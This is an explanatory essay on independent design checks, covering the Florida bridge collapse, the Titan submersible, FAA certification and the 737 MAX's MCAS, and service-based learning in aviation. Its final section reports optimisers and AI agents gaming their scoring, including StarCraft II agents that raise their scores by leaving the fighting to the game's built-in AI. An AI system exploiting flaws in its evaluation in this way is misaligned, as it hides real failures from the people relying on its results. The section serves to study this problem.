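The 53 m span was a concrete truss that failed at the joint where two of its members met the deck. Construction Dive reports that the load on this joint was almost double what the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had calculated, and that FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength. Sleipner's designers had made the same two errors.

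FIGG hired another company, Louis Berger, to review the design. Louis Berger lowered its price from $110,000 to $61,000 to get the work. It was not on the state's list of qualified reviewers, and its budget was too small to examine the joints. It also analysed only the finished bridge, but the main span fell during construction, before the rest of the bridge was in place. The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause of the collapse and the inadequate review as a contributing factor.

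Under the British rules, this bridge would have been in category 3 because of its span and its post-tensioned concrete, which is squeezed by steel rods to keep it from cracking. Florida also had a reviewer from a separate company. But the British rules require the checker to have experience and competence that the authority accepts, and to examine every aspect of the design.

The concrete began to crack three weeks before the collapse. Days before it, the cracks were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019). FIGG decided to retighten the rods in the cracked member, and nobody outside the company reviewed the plan. On the morning of the collapse, a FIGG employee took seven photographs of the cracks. The engineer responsible for the design did not look at the photographs before, during or after a 9 a.m. meeting about the cracks, ENR reports.

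The bridge fell that afternoon, just after workers had tightened the rods, with six lanes of the road still open to traffic. Equipment World's *NTSB* lists the state transport department, the university, the builder and the inspection consultants among those who failed to close the road. In Britain, a repair that affects a structure's strength is assigned the same checking category as the structure.

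### Titan: an outside check declined

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 m down. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of more than 3,300 m, killing all five people on board. Most of its hull was a cylinder of carbon-fibre composite, an unusual material for a passenger submersible.

Owners of such vessels normally submit them to a *classification society*, a private body that reviews the design against its own rules, witnesses the tests and inspects the vessel in service. Titan's operator, OceanGate, chose not to. It argued in 2019 that outside review would slow innovation and that most accidents come from operators' mistakes. Classification societies had little experience with hulls like Titan's, which would probably have made a review slow but also made thorough testing more important.

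OceanGate had many warnings about its submersible, Titan. In 2018 it dismissed its director of marine operations after he raised safety concerns, and more than 30 people from the submersible industry signed a letter urging the company to accept outside review. In 2019 Titan's first hull cracked and had to be replaced. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced from its 80th dive. Strain sensors on the second hull gave different readings afterwards, but OceanGate kept diving.

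The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that the disaster was preventable, and blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. The NTSB reported in October 2025 that OceanGate had not tested the hull enough to know its real strength, which was probably much lower than intended. It concluded that the bang came from damage to the composite, and that OceanGate had analysed its sensor data wrongly and did not realise the hull was damaged. The sensors had recorded the change, but nobody outside the company who could stop the dives was reviewing the data.

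### What makes a check independent

- *Separate information.* The checker should choose which documents to examine and be able to inspect and measure the real structure. Sleipner's outside consultancy saw only the documents that Statoil selected.
- *Separate tools.* The checker needs their own model, and preferably a different method, such as a hand calculation to set against a computer result.
- *Separate incentives.* The client or an authority should choose the checker and pay for the whole task. This is harder when a regulator delegates checks to the manufacturer's own staff, as the FAA did for the Boeing 737 MAX.
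- *Authority to stop the work.* A checker who finds a danger must be able to halt construction or use, or to reach someone who can, without losing their job.

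## Certifying an aircraft

An outside public authority, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in Europe, checks an airliner's design and can stop the work.

### From application to certificate

1. *Agree on the rules.* The manufacturer and the FAA settle which requirements the design must meet. For large airliners, most come from part 25 of the US aviation regulations. A manufacturer that modifies an existing type can apply for an amended certificate, and older rules may still apply to the parts it leaves alone.
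2. *Add special conditions.* If the rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes extra requirements for that aircraft. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it relied on special conditions for new flight-control technology until it updated the general rules.
3. *Agree on the means of compliance.* For each requirement, the manufacturer proposes a type of evidence, such as a calculation, a flight test or a comparison with a similar aircraft. The FAA publishes methods it will accept, but manufacturers may propose others.
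4. *Collect the evidence.* This stage includes the structural tests. For the 737 MAX 10, Boeing also made nearly 1,000 test flights and ran 1,000 hours of ground tests, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.
5. *Make the findings.* For each requirement, someone with the FAA's authority decides whether the evidence shows compliance.
6. *Issue the type certificate.* The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, to show that it can build copies that match the design.

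Certification can take years. Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays* notes that the aircraft first flew in June 2021. The FAA certified it in October 2026.

### Who makes the findings

The FAA delegates many findings to the manufacturer. Under an *organization designation authorization*, employees paid by Boeing examine evidence and make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to make itself, and these should include the ones that involve new or safety-critical features.

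The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to review every calculation. One weakness is that these employees have to judge work that their own employer wants approved. Another is that the FAA must understand a feature to decide whether to keep the finding for itself, and it learns about new features mainly from the manufacturer.

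### Grading failures by their consequences

Aircraft systems, such as hydraulics, electrics and flight computers, must meet a rule called 14 CFR 25.1309. Its starting point is that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and that no such failure may be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can show compliance:

1. List what each system does, and every way in which it could stop doing it or do it wrongly. The results are *failure conditions*, such as "both pilots' displays show the same wrong speed".
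2. Grade each condition by its worst effects on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers.
3. Look up the permitted probability for that grade.
4. Find the causes. Engineers work upwards from each part that could fail, and downwards from each failure condition to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
5. Calculate the probability of the serious conditions, and check that failures treated as independent really are.

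| Grade | Typical effects | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and never from a single failure |

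The grade also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. For a major condition, a similar system's good record may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis.

A failure's grade often depends on how the pilots respond. A failure that they can easily correct may count as major, although it would be catastrophic if they did nothing. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If pilots would recognise the problem and responding is not too much work, analysts may assume that they respond correctly. The manufacturer should check this assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need to confirm it in a simulator.

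### Where one in a billion came from

The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were writing standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the FAA, they reasoned roughly as follows:

- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
- About a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
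- Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition was impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

Vertical, an aviation magazine, reaches the same target by starting from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and adding that new aircraft should be safer than old ones. The target is therefore based on round numbers and a policy choice, and the 100 conditions were a convenient assumption.

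Large fleets fly enough hours that even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per flight hour matters. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine.

The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It also warns that a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make a design compliant if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

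### Two channels and a common cause

No manufacturer can test a part for billions of hours, so designers reach such low probabilities by duplicating equipment. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which is enough to fly it. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, and both work at the start of a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

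This is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic condition. But now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, leaking fluid, or the same software mistake in each. The probability is then about

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

The common cause makes the loss of both channels 1,000 times as likely, which puts its probability at 100 times the limit. A third channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

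| Channels | All failures independent | 1% of failures disable every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | About 1 in 10 million |

The limit is met only if fewer than about one in 10,000 channel failures have a common cause. By the same reasoning as for a run of successful tests, showing this from experience would take about 30,000 channel failures, none of them with a common cause. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that is three billion hours of operation. Even with duplication, then, showing that a design meets the limit would take more operating experience than anyone can collect.

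Engineers check the design for common causes, which are single events or errors that could make several parts fail. They examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that one fire or burst pipe could damage, trace the effects of outside events such as lightning, and look for shared mistakes in specification, manufacture and maintenance. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A known common cause that could lead to catastrophe is therefore normally unacceptable, however rare it is.

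### Failures that nobody notices

Duplication also stops working if one channel has a *latent failure*, which triggers no warning and goes unnoticed when it happens. The aircraft can then fly for months with only one working channel.

Until 2024 the US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying such designs. Two examples, with invented figures, show the gap:

- A part fails once in 100 million hours, and its backup has already failed unnoticed in 10% of aircraft. The average probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1 billion per hour, which meets the limit. But one aircraft in ten has no backup.
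- A part fails once in 10,000 hours, and its backup has failed unnoticed in one aircraft in 100,000. The average is again 1 in 1 billion, but the few aircraft without a backup are in serious danger.

The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent (hidden) failures as far as practical and minimise how long any others stay hidden. Stricter limits apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that further protection is impractical, that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and that an aircraft with one of them has no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per hour. The first example exceeds the limit on hidden failures, and the second exceeds the limit on the hourly chance of catastrophe.

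Inspections are one way to meet the first limit. If a backup fails silently once in a million hours, checking it every 1,000 hours keeps the probability that it has already failed at or below 1 in 1,000. The rule makes necessary inspections a mandatory part of the maintenance instructions. Manufacturers previously included them as industry practice.

In 2010, an advisory group recommended consistent criteria for latent failures, and Europe adopted them in January 2020. The American rule applies to new certification projects, so older designs can keep flying without meeting it.

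### How MCAS grew

The best-known failure of this procedure involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines added lift that made the control column feel too light. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

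Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if sensors detected both a high nose angle and a strong turning force. Flight tests then revealed a similar problem at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the turning-force condition. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, could now activate it. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

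### A rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing had graded an unintended MCAS movement as "major" in normal flight. The Indonesian accident investigators, quoted by AirInsight, concluded that this grade did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings.

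The grade was based on the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds. This assumption followed FAA guidance, but a September 2019 NTSB report found that Boeing's simulator tests had only moved the tail, without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real sensor failure could also shake the control column to warn of a stall, and set off warnings about speed and altitude.

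The consequences of the grade are easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours:

| Assumption about the pilots | Probability of catastrophe per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They always recover | None from this cause | Meets the limit for a major condition |
| They fail to recover in 1 case in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Meets the number, but a single failure can be catastrophic |
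| They fail to recover in 1 case in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times too high |

The hardware is the same in every row. Only the assumption about the pilots decides whether one sensor is enough.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the tail's electric motor and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not switch off the motor, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

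In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, listed the assumptions about pilot response and the reliance on one sensor among the contributing factors. It also found problems with the sensor's repair, the airline's maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The two crews responded differently to the same fault, which is strong evidence against assuming that pilots will always respond correctly.

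On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. This crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days.

### What the FAA did not know

The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Different groups had received separate pieces of information about it, which made it hard to recognise the effects of the later changes.

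Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators on MCAS. The FAA assigned too few specialists to the project, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to properly judge Boeing's plan for certifying it. The review panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

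In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expansion of MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two, the only person to stand trial.

The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tail as the first three safety issues in its review. The revised MCAS, in service since late 2020, compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

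### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work. The Act also called for clearer documentation of failure modes and assumed pilot response times, and the FAA added this to its guidance on section 25.1309 in 2024.

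The reforms have changed how the FAA handles new versions of the aircraft. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and warnings. Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the Act.

The MAX 10 has a new system that detects false angle-of-attack readings. It blocks them from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value, and identifies the faulty sensor for the pilots. By October 2029, airlines must have fitted existing MAX aircraft with the improved protection and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

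The FAA has also returned to Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA had taken over this final approval for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing took weekly turns issuing the certificates, and their inspectors reached similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing regained the full authority in July 2026. Because this authority covers only finished aircraft, the similar findings don't show how well Boeing's staff judge a design.

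### A sound method or a blind one?

Many people who studied the case concluded that the method was sound and that Boeing and the FAA had applied it badly. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had missed the problem (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the international reviewers wanted to improve the certification system rather than replace it. The rules already banned catastrophic single failures, and a correct severity grade would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

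The other reading is that the method cannot reliably expose a wrong assumption. The grade determines how much analysis engineers do, but they may discover that the grade is wrong only by doing more analysis than it requires. Boeing's three-second figure came from official guidance, so an honest manufacturer could have made the same mistake. Vertical points out that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain valid throughout an aircraft's life. The 2024 guidance still allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will respond correctly, though it also tells them to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all.

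The first reading explains the single sensor well, because anyone who had the drawings and knew what MCAS could do might have noticed it. The second better explains the mistake about the pilots, whose behaviour nobody can deduce from a drawing. Even so, a small experiment could have exposed that mistake. If a third of crews could not cope with the complete failure, a trial of ten crews would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Showing that fewer than one crew in 10,000 would fail would take about 30,000 successful trials. A few simulator trials can therefore reveal a badly wrong assumption about pilots, but simulators cannot provide the evidence needed to let a catastrophic condition depend on the pilots' response.

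## Learning from aircraft in service

Authorities have approved many new airliners based on claims that their critical systems will almost never fail, and most have since proved about as reliable as promised. Downer calls this the aviation paradox, because it should be impossible to know such a thing in advance. Manufacturers can't test an airliner for billions of hours, and calculations can't rule out a cause of failure that nobody thought of. Downer's explanation is that engineers learn much of what they know from earlier aircraft in service, and less from tests and models than the official procedure suggests.

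### Downer's explanation

Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, so even rare failures eventually occur and engineers can count them. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, which Downer calls *design stability*, so the service record of older aircraft stays relevant to newer ones. The industry also investigates its failures and uses the findings to refine the next design. Downer calls this *recursive practice*, a term from the historian Edward Constant.

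A long record and a stable design are enough to predict reliability. In Downer's account, the FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, judges that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. An army estimates the reliability of its rifles similarly, by counting how often they have failed. Making aircraft more reliable also requires what Downer calls recursive practice, in which engineers study failures in service and use what they learn to improve the design.

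Experience in service matters more as the reliability target rises. If a system may fail only once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to foresee the conditions that arise about that often. For each tenfold increase in required reliability, they must foresee conditions ten times as rare, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Tests and models become less likely to include all of these conditions.

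### From a defect report to a compulsory repair

1. *Report.* Airlines and manufacturers must tell the authority about serious defects. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also report near misses.
2. *Investigate.* After an accident, a body such as the NTSB examines the wreckage and flight recorders and recommends changes.
3. *Advise.* The manufacturer sends airlines a *service bulletin* that describes an inspection or repair.
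4. *Compel.* If the defect is dangerous and likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, the authority issues an *airworthiness directive*. This is a legal order that states which aircraft it covers, what the airline must do and by when.
5. *Revise.* Engineers change the design, the tests or the rules. Boeing collects such lessons in an internal volume that it consults when it plans a new airliner.

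Near misses have become more valuable because accidents are now so rare. There were 51 fatal airline accidents in 1929, and the same rate per mile would now mean over 7,000 a year (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*, on Carl Macrae's study of airline safety investigators). Some near misses are obvious, as when a Boeing 747 cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989, but others leave no trace. For example, a controller who almost confuses two flights may never realise it. Investigations can also take too long, and the airlines' trade association, IATA, is concerned that delays are holding back improvements (AVweb, *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*).

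For slow damage such as fatigue, engineers base inspection intervals on how fast cracks grow. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably find to the size at which the structure becomes unsafe. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If they find 90% of such cracks at each inspection and the misses are independent, they will miss one crack in 1,000 all three times.

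### The 737's glued joints

The defect behind the Aloha accident of 1988 went through all these stages, some of them too late. On early 737s, Boeing glued the overlapping skin panels together as well as riveting them. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep refrigerated. Downer explains that moisture condensed on the tape if it was too cold when they applied it, and that the glue began to set too early if it was too warm. Either could weaken the bond. The correction took more than 16 years:

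- In 1972 Boeing changed the joint on new aircraft and advised airlines to inspect the old ones.
- In 1987, after reports of cracks, Boeing told airlines to check all the lengthwise joints. The FAA made inspections compulsory, but only for one joint on each side.
- In April 1988 the Aloha fuselage tore open. The NTSB concluded that the failure had begun in a joint that the FAA's directive did not cover.
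- In 1989 the NTSB blamed the airline's inspections. It also listed the narrow directive, and the lack of a permanent repair, as contributing factors.
- The FAA extended the inspections and required airlines to replace rivets in the affected joints of older 737s.

Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn and open a flap, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches, and Downer reports that engineers did not believe tiny cracks could grow that long between inspections. But when cracks join up, there is much less time to find them. In the example above, this might cut the 12,000 flights to 3,000, so an inspection every 4,000 flights could come too late.

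Downer credits the investigation with moving maintenance, beyond just the 737, away from trusting a calculated safe life and towards *damage tolerance*, in which engineers assume that cracks exist and work out how fast they grow. He adds that if the aircraft had disappeared over the ocean, others would surely have failed in the same way before anyone knew why.

Corrections can be much faster. In April 2011 a hole about five feet long opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737, this time because of bad riveting at the factory. Within four days the FAA ordered inspections of similar aircraft, and airlines found cracks in several others.

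### The record so far

IATA (2026) counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The rates below are the latest ten-year averages available, which for the first two generations date from before the aircraft became rare.

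| First service | Main new feature | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Early jets | 2.45 |
| 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 |
| 1988 | Fly-by-wire: computers carry out the pilots' commands and can block dangerous ones | 0.04 |

These rates include accidents caused by pilots, weather and maintenance, but only accidents caused by the aircraft themselves should be compared with the certification target. The 2001 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* lists 211 *hull losses* (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) in 1991–2000. Investigators had established the main cause of 146, and in 19 of those it was the aircraft. Jets made about 160 million flights in that decade, or roughly 300 million hours. That is one loss caused by the aircraft per 16 million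 hours, or one per 11 million if the unexplained losses had the same mix of causes. The record therefore meets the overall target of less than one per 10 million hours.

Service experience cannot confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for any single failure condition. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the total flying time of all Western jets since 1959 at 1.969 billion hours. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in that time, the record would still fall short of the three billion hours needed.

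### Concorde

If the explanation is right, an airliner that departed from earlier designs should have a worse record, and Downer gives Concorde as an example. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners. That speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and after one crashed near Paris in July 2000, the authorities grounded the rest for over a year.

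Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. Boeing's 2001 edition gives 12.05 hull losses per million flights for Concorde and 1.75 for all jets. But Concorde's rate comes from one crash in about 83,000 flights (Downer estimates 50,000). An aircraft as safe as the average jet would have about a 14% chance of at least one loss in 83,000 flights. Concorde's rate of zero before the crash was equally uninformative. The crash makes Downer's conclusion more likely but falls well short of proving it.

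The crash began when a tyre burst and debris ruptured a fuel tank. Concorde's tyres had burst dozens of times before, and in a few cases debris had pierced a tank. Engineers made some changes after those incidents, but they fitted tank linings and stronger tyres only after the 2000 crash. A shortage of flying hours was only part of the problem, because similar failures had already occurred in the small fleet.

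### Nuclear reactors

Downer judges that reactors and airliners need roughly the same reliability per hour, because a meltdown is far worse than an air crash but there are far fewer reactors than airliners. Even if the roughly 400 power reactors operating in 2011 had all run since 1954, when the first one supplied a grid, they would have accumulated only about 23,000 reactor-years, or 200 million hours. Jets flew 78 million hours in 2025 alone, according to Boeing.

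Downer cites estimates ranging from one serious meltdown in 1,300 reactor-years to one in 3,600, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. To show that a new generation of reactors had a rate below one in 30,000 reactor-years, operators would need about 90,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. With 400 reactors, that would take 225 years.

Reactors also differ from one another more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water as a coolant, others heavy water or gas, and builders adapt each plant to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, a good safety record at one of those plants would be little evidence that another is safe.

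The variety among reactor designs is partly a choice, since France built most of its reactors to a few standard designs. In 2021 its operator, EDF, found unexpected cracks in safety pipes at one reactor, then inspected others and found the same problem in several. Recursive practice can therefore work for reactors too. But it corrects only the problems that inspectors find, and even a standardised fleet has too few reactors for anyone to measure how often they will melt down.

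### New designs that did well

The 787 is a difficult case for the thesis because its airframe is largely composite, and much of what engineers knew about airframes concerned aluminium. Boeing lists no 787 hull losses through 2025, but it leaves out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. The A380, which also uses a lot of composite, has had no hull losses.

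Downer replies that military aircraft had already used these materials for decades. Armed forces accept more risk for better performance, so they unintentionally test new technology for the airlines. Airliner manufacturers also adopted composites gradually. Flight International notes that Airbus introduced a carbon-fibre tail fin on the A310 in 1985 and used more of the material in each new model.

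This reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. In 2010 Downer had used a new composite panel as his example of an innovation that makes unforeseen accidents more likely. If designs are judged radical only after they fail, no record could contradict the theory. He acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to measure innovativeness. A fairer test would compare later accidents with engineers' ratings of each design's novelty, made before it entered service.

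Fly-by-wire is a stronger objection because there is much more data. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports over 293 million flights by aircraft with this technology. These aircraft had a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control than the previous generation. Airbus built most of them and has an interest in the comparison, and newer aircraft may also have better-equipped operators. Still, aircraft with a major innovation clearly achieved an excellent safety record.

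But part of that record came from corrections made after aircraft entered service. In 1992 an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation was that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a different mode, in which "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus then changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

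Some familiar designs have also had poor safety records. The MD-11 was an updated DC-10, and by 2000 five had been lost, a rate of 5.21 per million flights, three times the average for all jets. The 737 MAX, which crashed twice, was also an update. In 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX because the factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. Downer regards these MAX failures as avoidable errors, unlike the Aloha accident, and suspects that Boeing's culture had deteriorated. He also notes that regulators cannot define exactly what counts as a "light modification". Keeping a design stable therefore helps only if engineers correctly judge which small changes matter.

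### What theory carries from one design to the next

Downer underrates engineering theory in arguing that the lessons of accidents are usually very specific, and that anyone with a fundamentally different design "would have to start almost from the beginning". Engineers learned from the Comet crashes about fatigue in pressurised cabins of every shape, including Concorde's. Calculations of crack growth apply to any metal joint, once someone has measured how cracks grow in that metal.

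Theory is most useful for failure modes that engineers already know. The equations for crack growth existed before the Aloha accident, but the engineers had not applied them to a corroded joint in which many cracks could link up, and could not do so until someone realised that this could happen.

The accident rates give a rough idea of how much each source of knowledge contributes. Concorde's designers relied on theory, tests and what they could borrow from earlier aircraft, and it crashed once in about 83,000 flights. The fly-by-wire generation has about one fatal accident in 25 million flights, a rate some 300 times lower. One crash is too few for a precise comparison, and better training and air traffic control account for part of the difference. But the gap suggests that theory and tests can make a radically new aircraft fairly safe, and that making today's airliners much safer also took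 decades of correction.

When a new airliner approved by the FAA proves safe, that is partly because engineers and regulators have corrected problems found in earlier aircraft. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents from 1959 to 2025, in which 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others died. Many of these accidents revealed nothing new about design, but some exposed dangers that no test had found. The good record of certified airliners is therefore weak evidence of how well the same checks would work on a design with no close predecessors. Much of the missing experience would have to come from the first people to use such a design.

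## Checking designs produced by optimisers and AI systems

A load test on a finished bridge gives the same evidence whether a person or a program designed it. But most checks take place before anything is built, and how strongly a good result supports the design then depends on how the designer arrived at it. A human engineer usually draws a few candidates that resemble earlier successes and checks the chosen one. An *optimiser*, a program that searches for the design with the best score, may run the check on thousands of candidates and use the scores to choose among them. Errors in the check then affect which design it chooses.

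### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an optimiser scores 1,000 equally strong designs, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The highest score will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the true strength, so the winning design will appear about 16% stronger than it is (3.24 × 5%). Even if the scoring isn't biased for or against any design, choosing the highest score selects the design whose strength was most overestimated. This effect is called the *optimiser's curse*.

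| Equally good designs scored | How much the winner's score overstates it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% |

This can remove much of a safety margin. In the earlier example of a part with an average strength of 70 and an average load of 40, the chance of failure was 6 in 100,000. If 70 was the highest score among 1,000 equally strong designs, the true average strength is about 60, and the chance of failure is about 500 in 100,000.

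The curse is milder when the designs' true strengths differ. If these also vary by 5%, the best score is about 23% above average, and on average half of that lead is real. A second score for the winner, with a new random error, does not have this bias.

### Errors that a search can find

A second score doesn't help if the error is systematic, because the same design gets the same wrong score again. For example, the shelf-bracket model with the rigid wall and back plate predicts a sag of 2.5 mm instead of the real 4.0 mm. The missing 1.5 mm is assumed here to come from the plate bending. The plate's thickness doesn't affect the predicted sag, so an optimiser that can move metal from the plate to the arm will do so. Because bending stiffness grows with the cube of thickness, making the arm 10% thicker and the plate 25% thinner reduces the predicted sag to 1.9 mm but increases the real sag to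 5.4 mm. A person using the same model would probably have kept a plate of normal thickness out of habit.

Some searches have found much stranger errors. In the 1990s the Swedish software engineer Robert Feldt used artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, to design a controller for a cable that stops landing aircraft. Some candidates braked hard enough to wreck a real aircraft but got near-perfect scores, because the program could not store such a large force and recorded it as zero.

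*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes similar trouble with an AI-guided search for solar panels arranged in three-dimensional shapes. The first winning designs seemed about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air. A coding agent spotted this and added a rule that penalised structures with panels not connected to the ground. The next winners contained overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide, which let the simulated sunlight through without casting a shadow. After the team fixed that fault too, the search produced a design that collected 2.9% more energy than an open cube of equal panel area published in 2012, though the fixes cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

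The same thing happens outside engineering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AI agents that were learning to command units in the video game StarCraft II. Their scores rose as expected, but the agents were leaving the fighting to the game's built-in AI.

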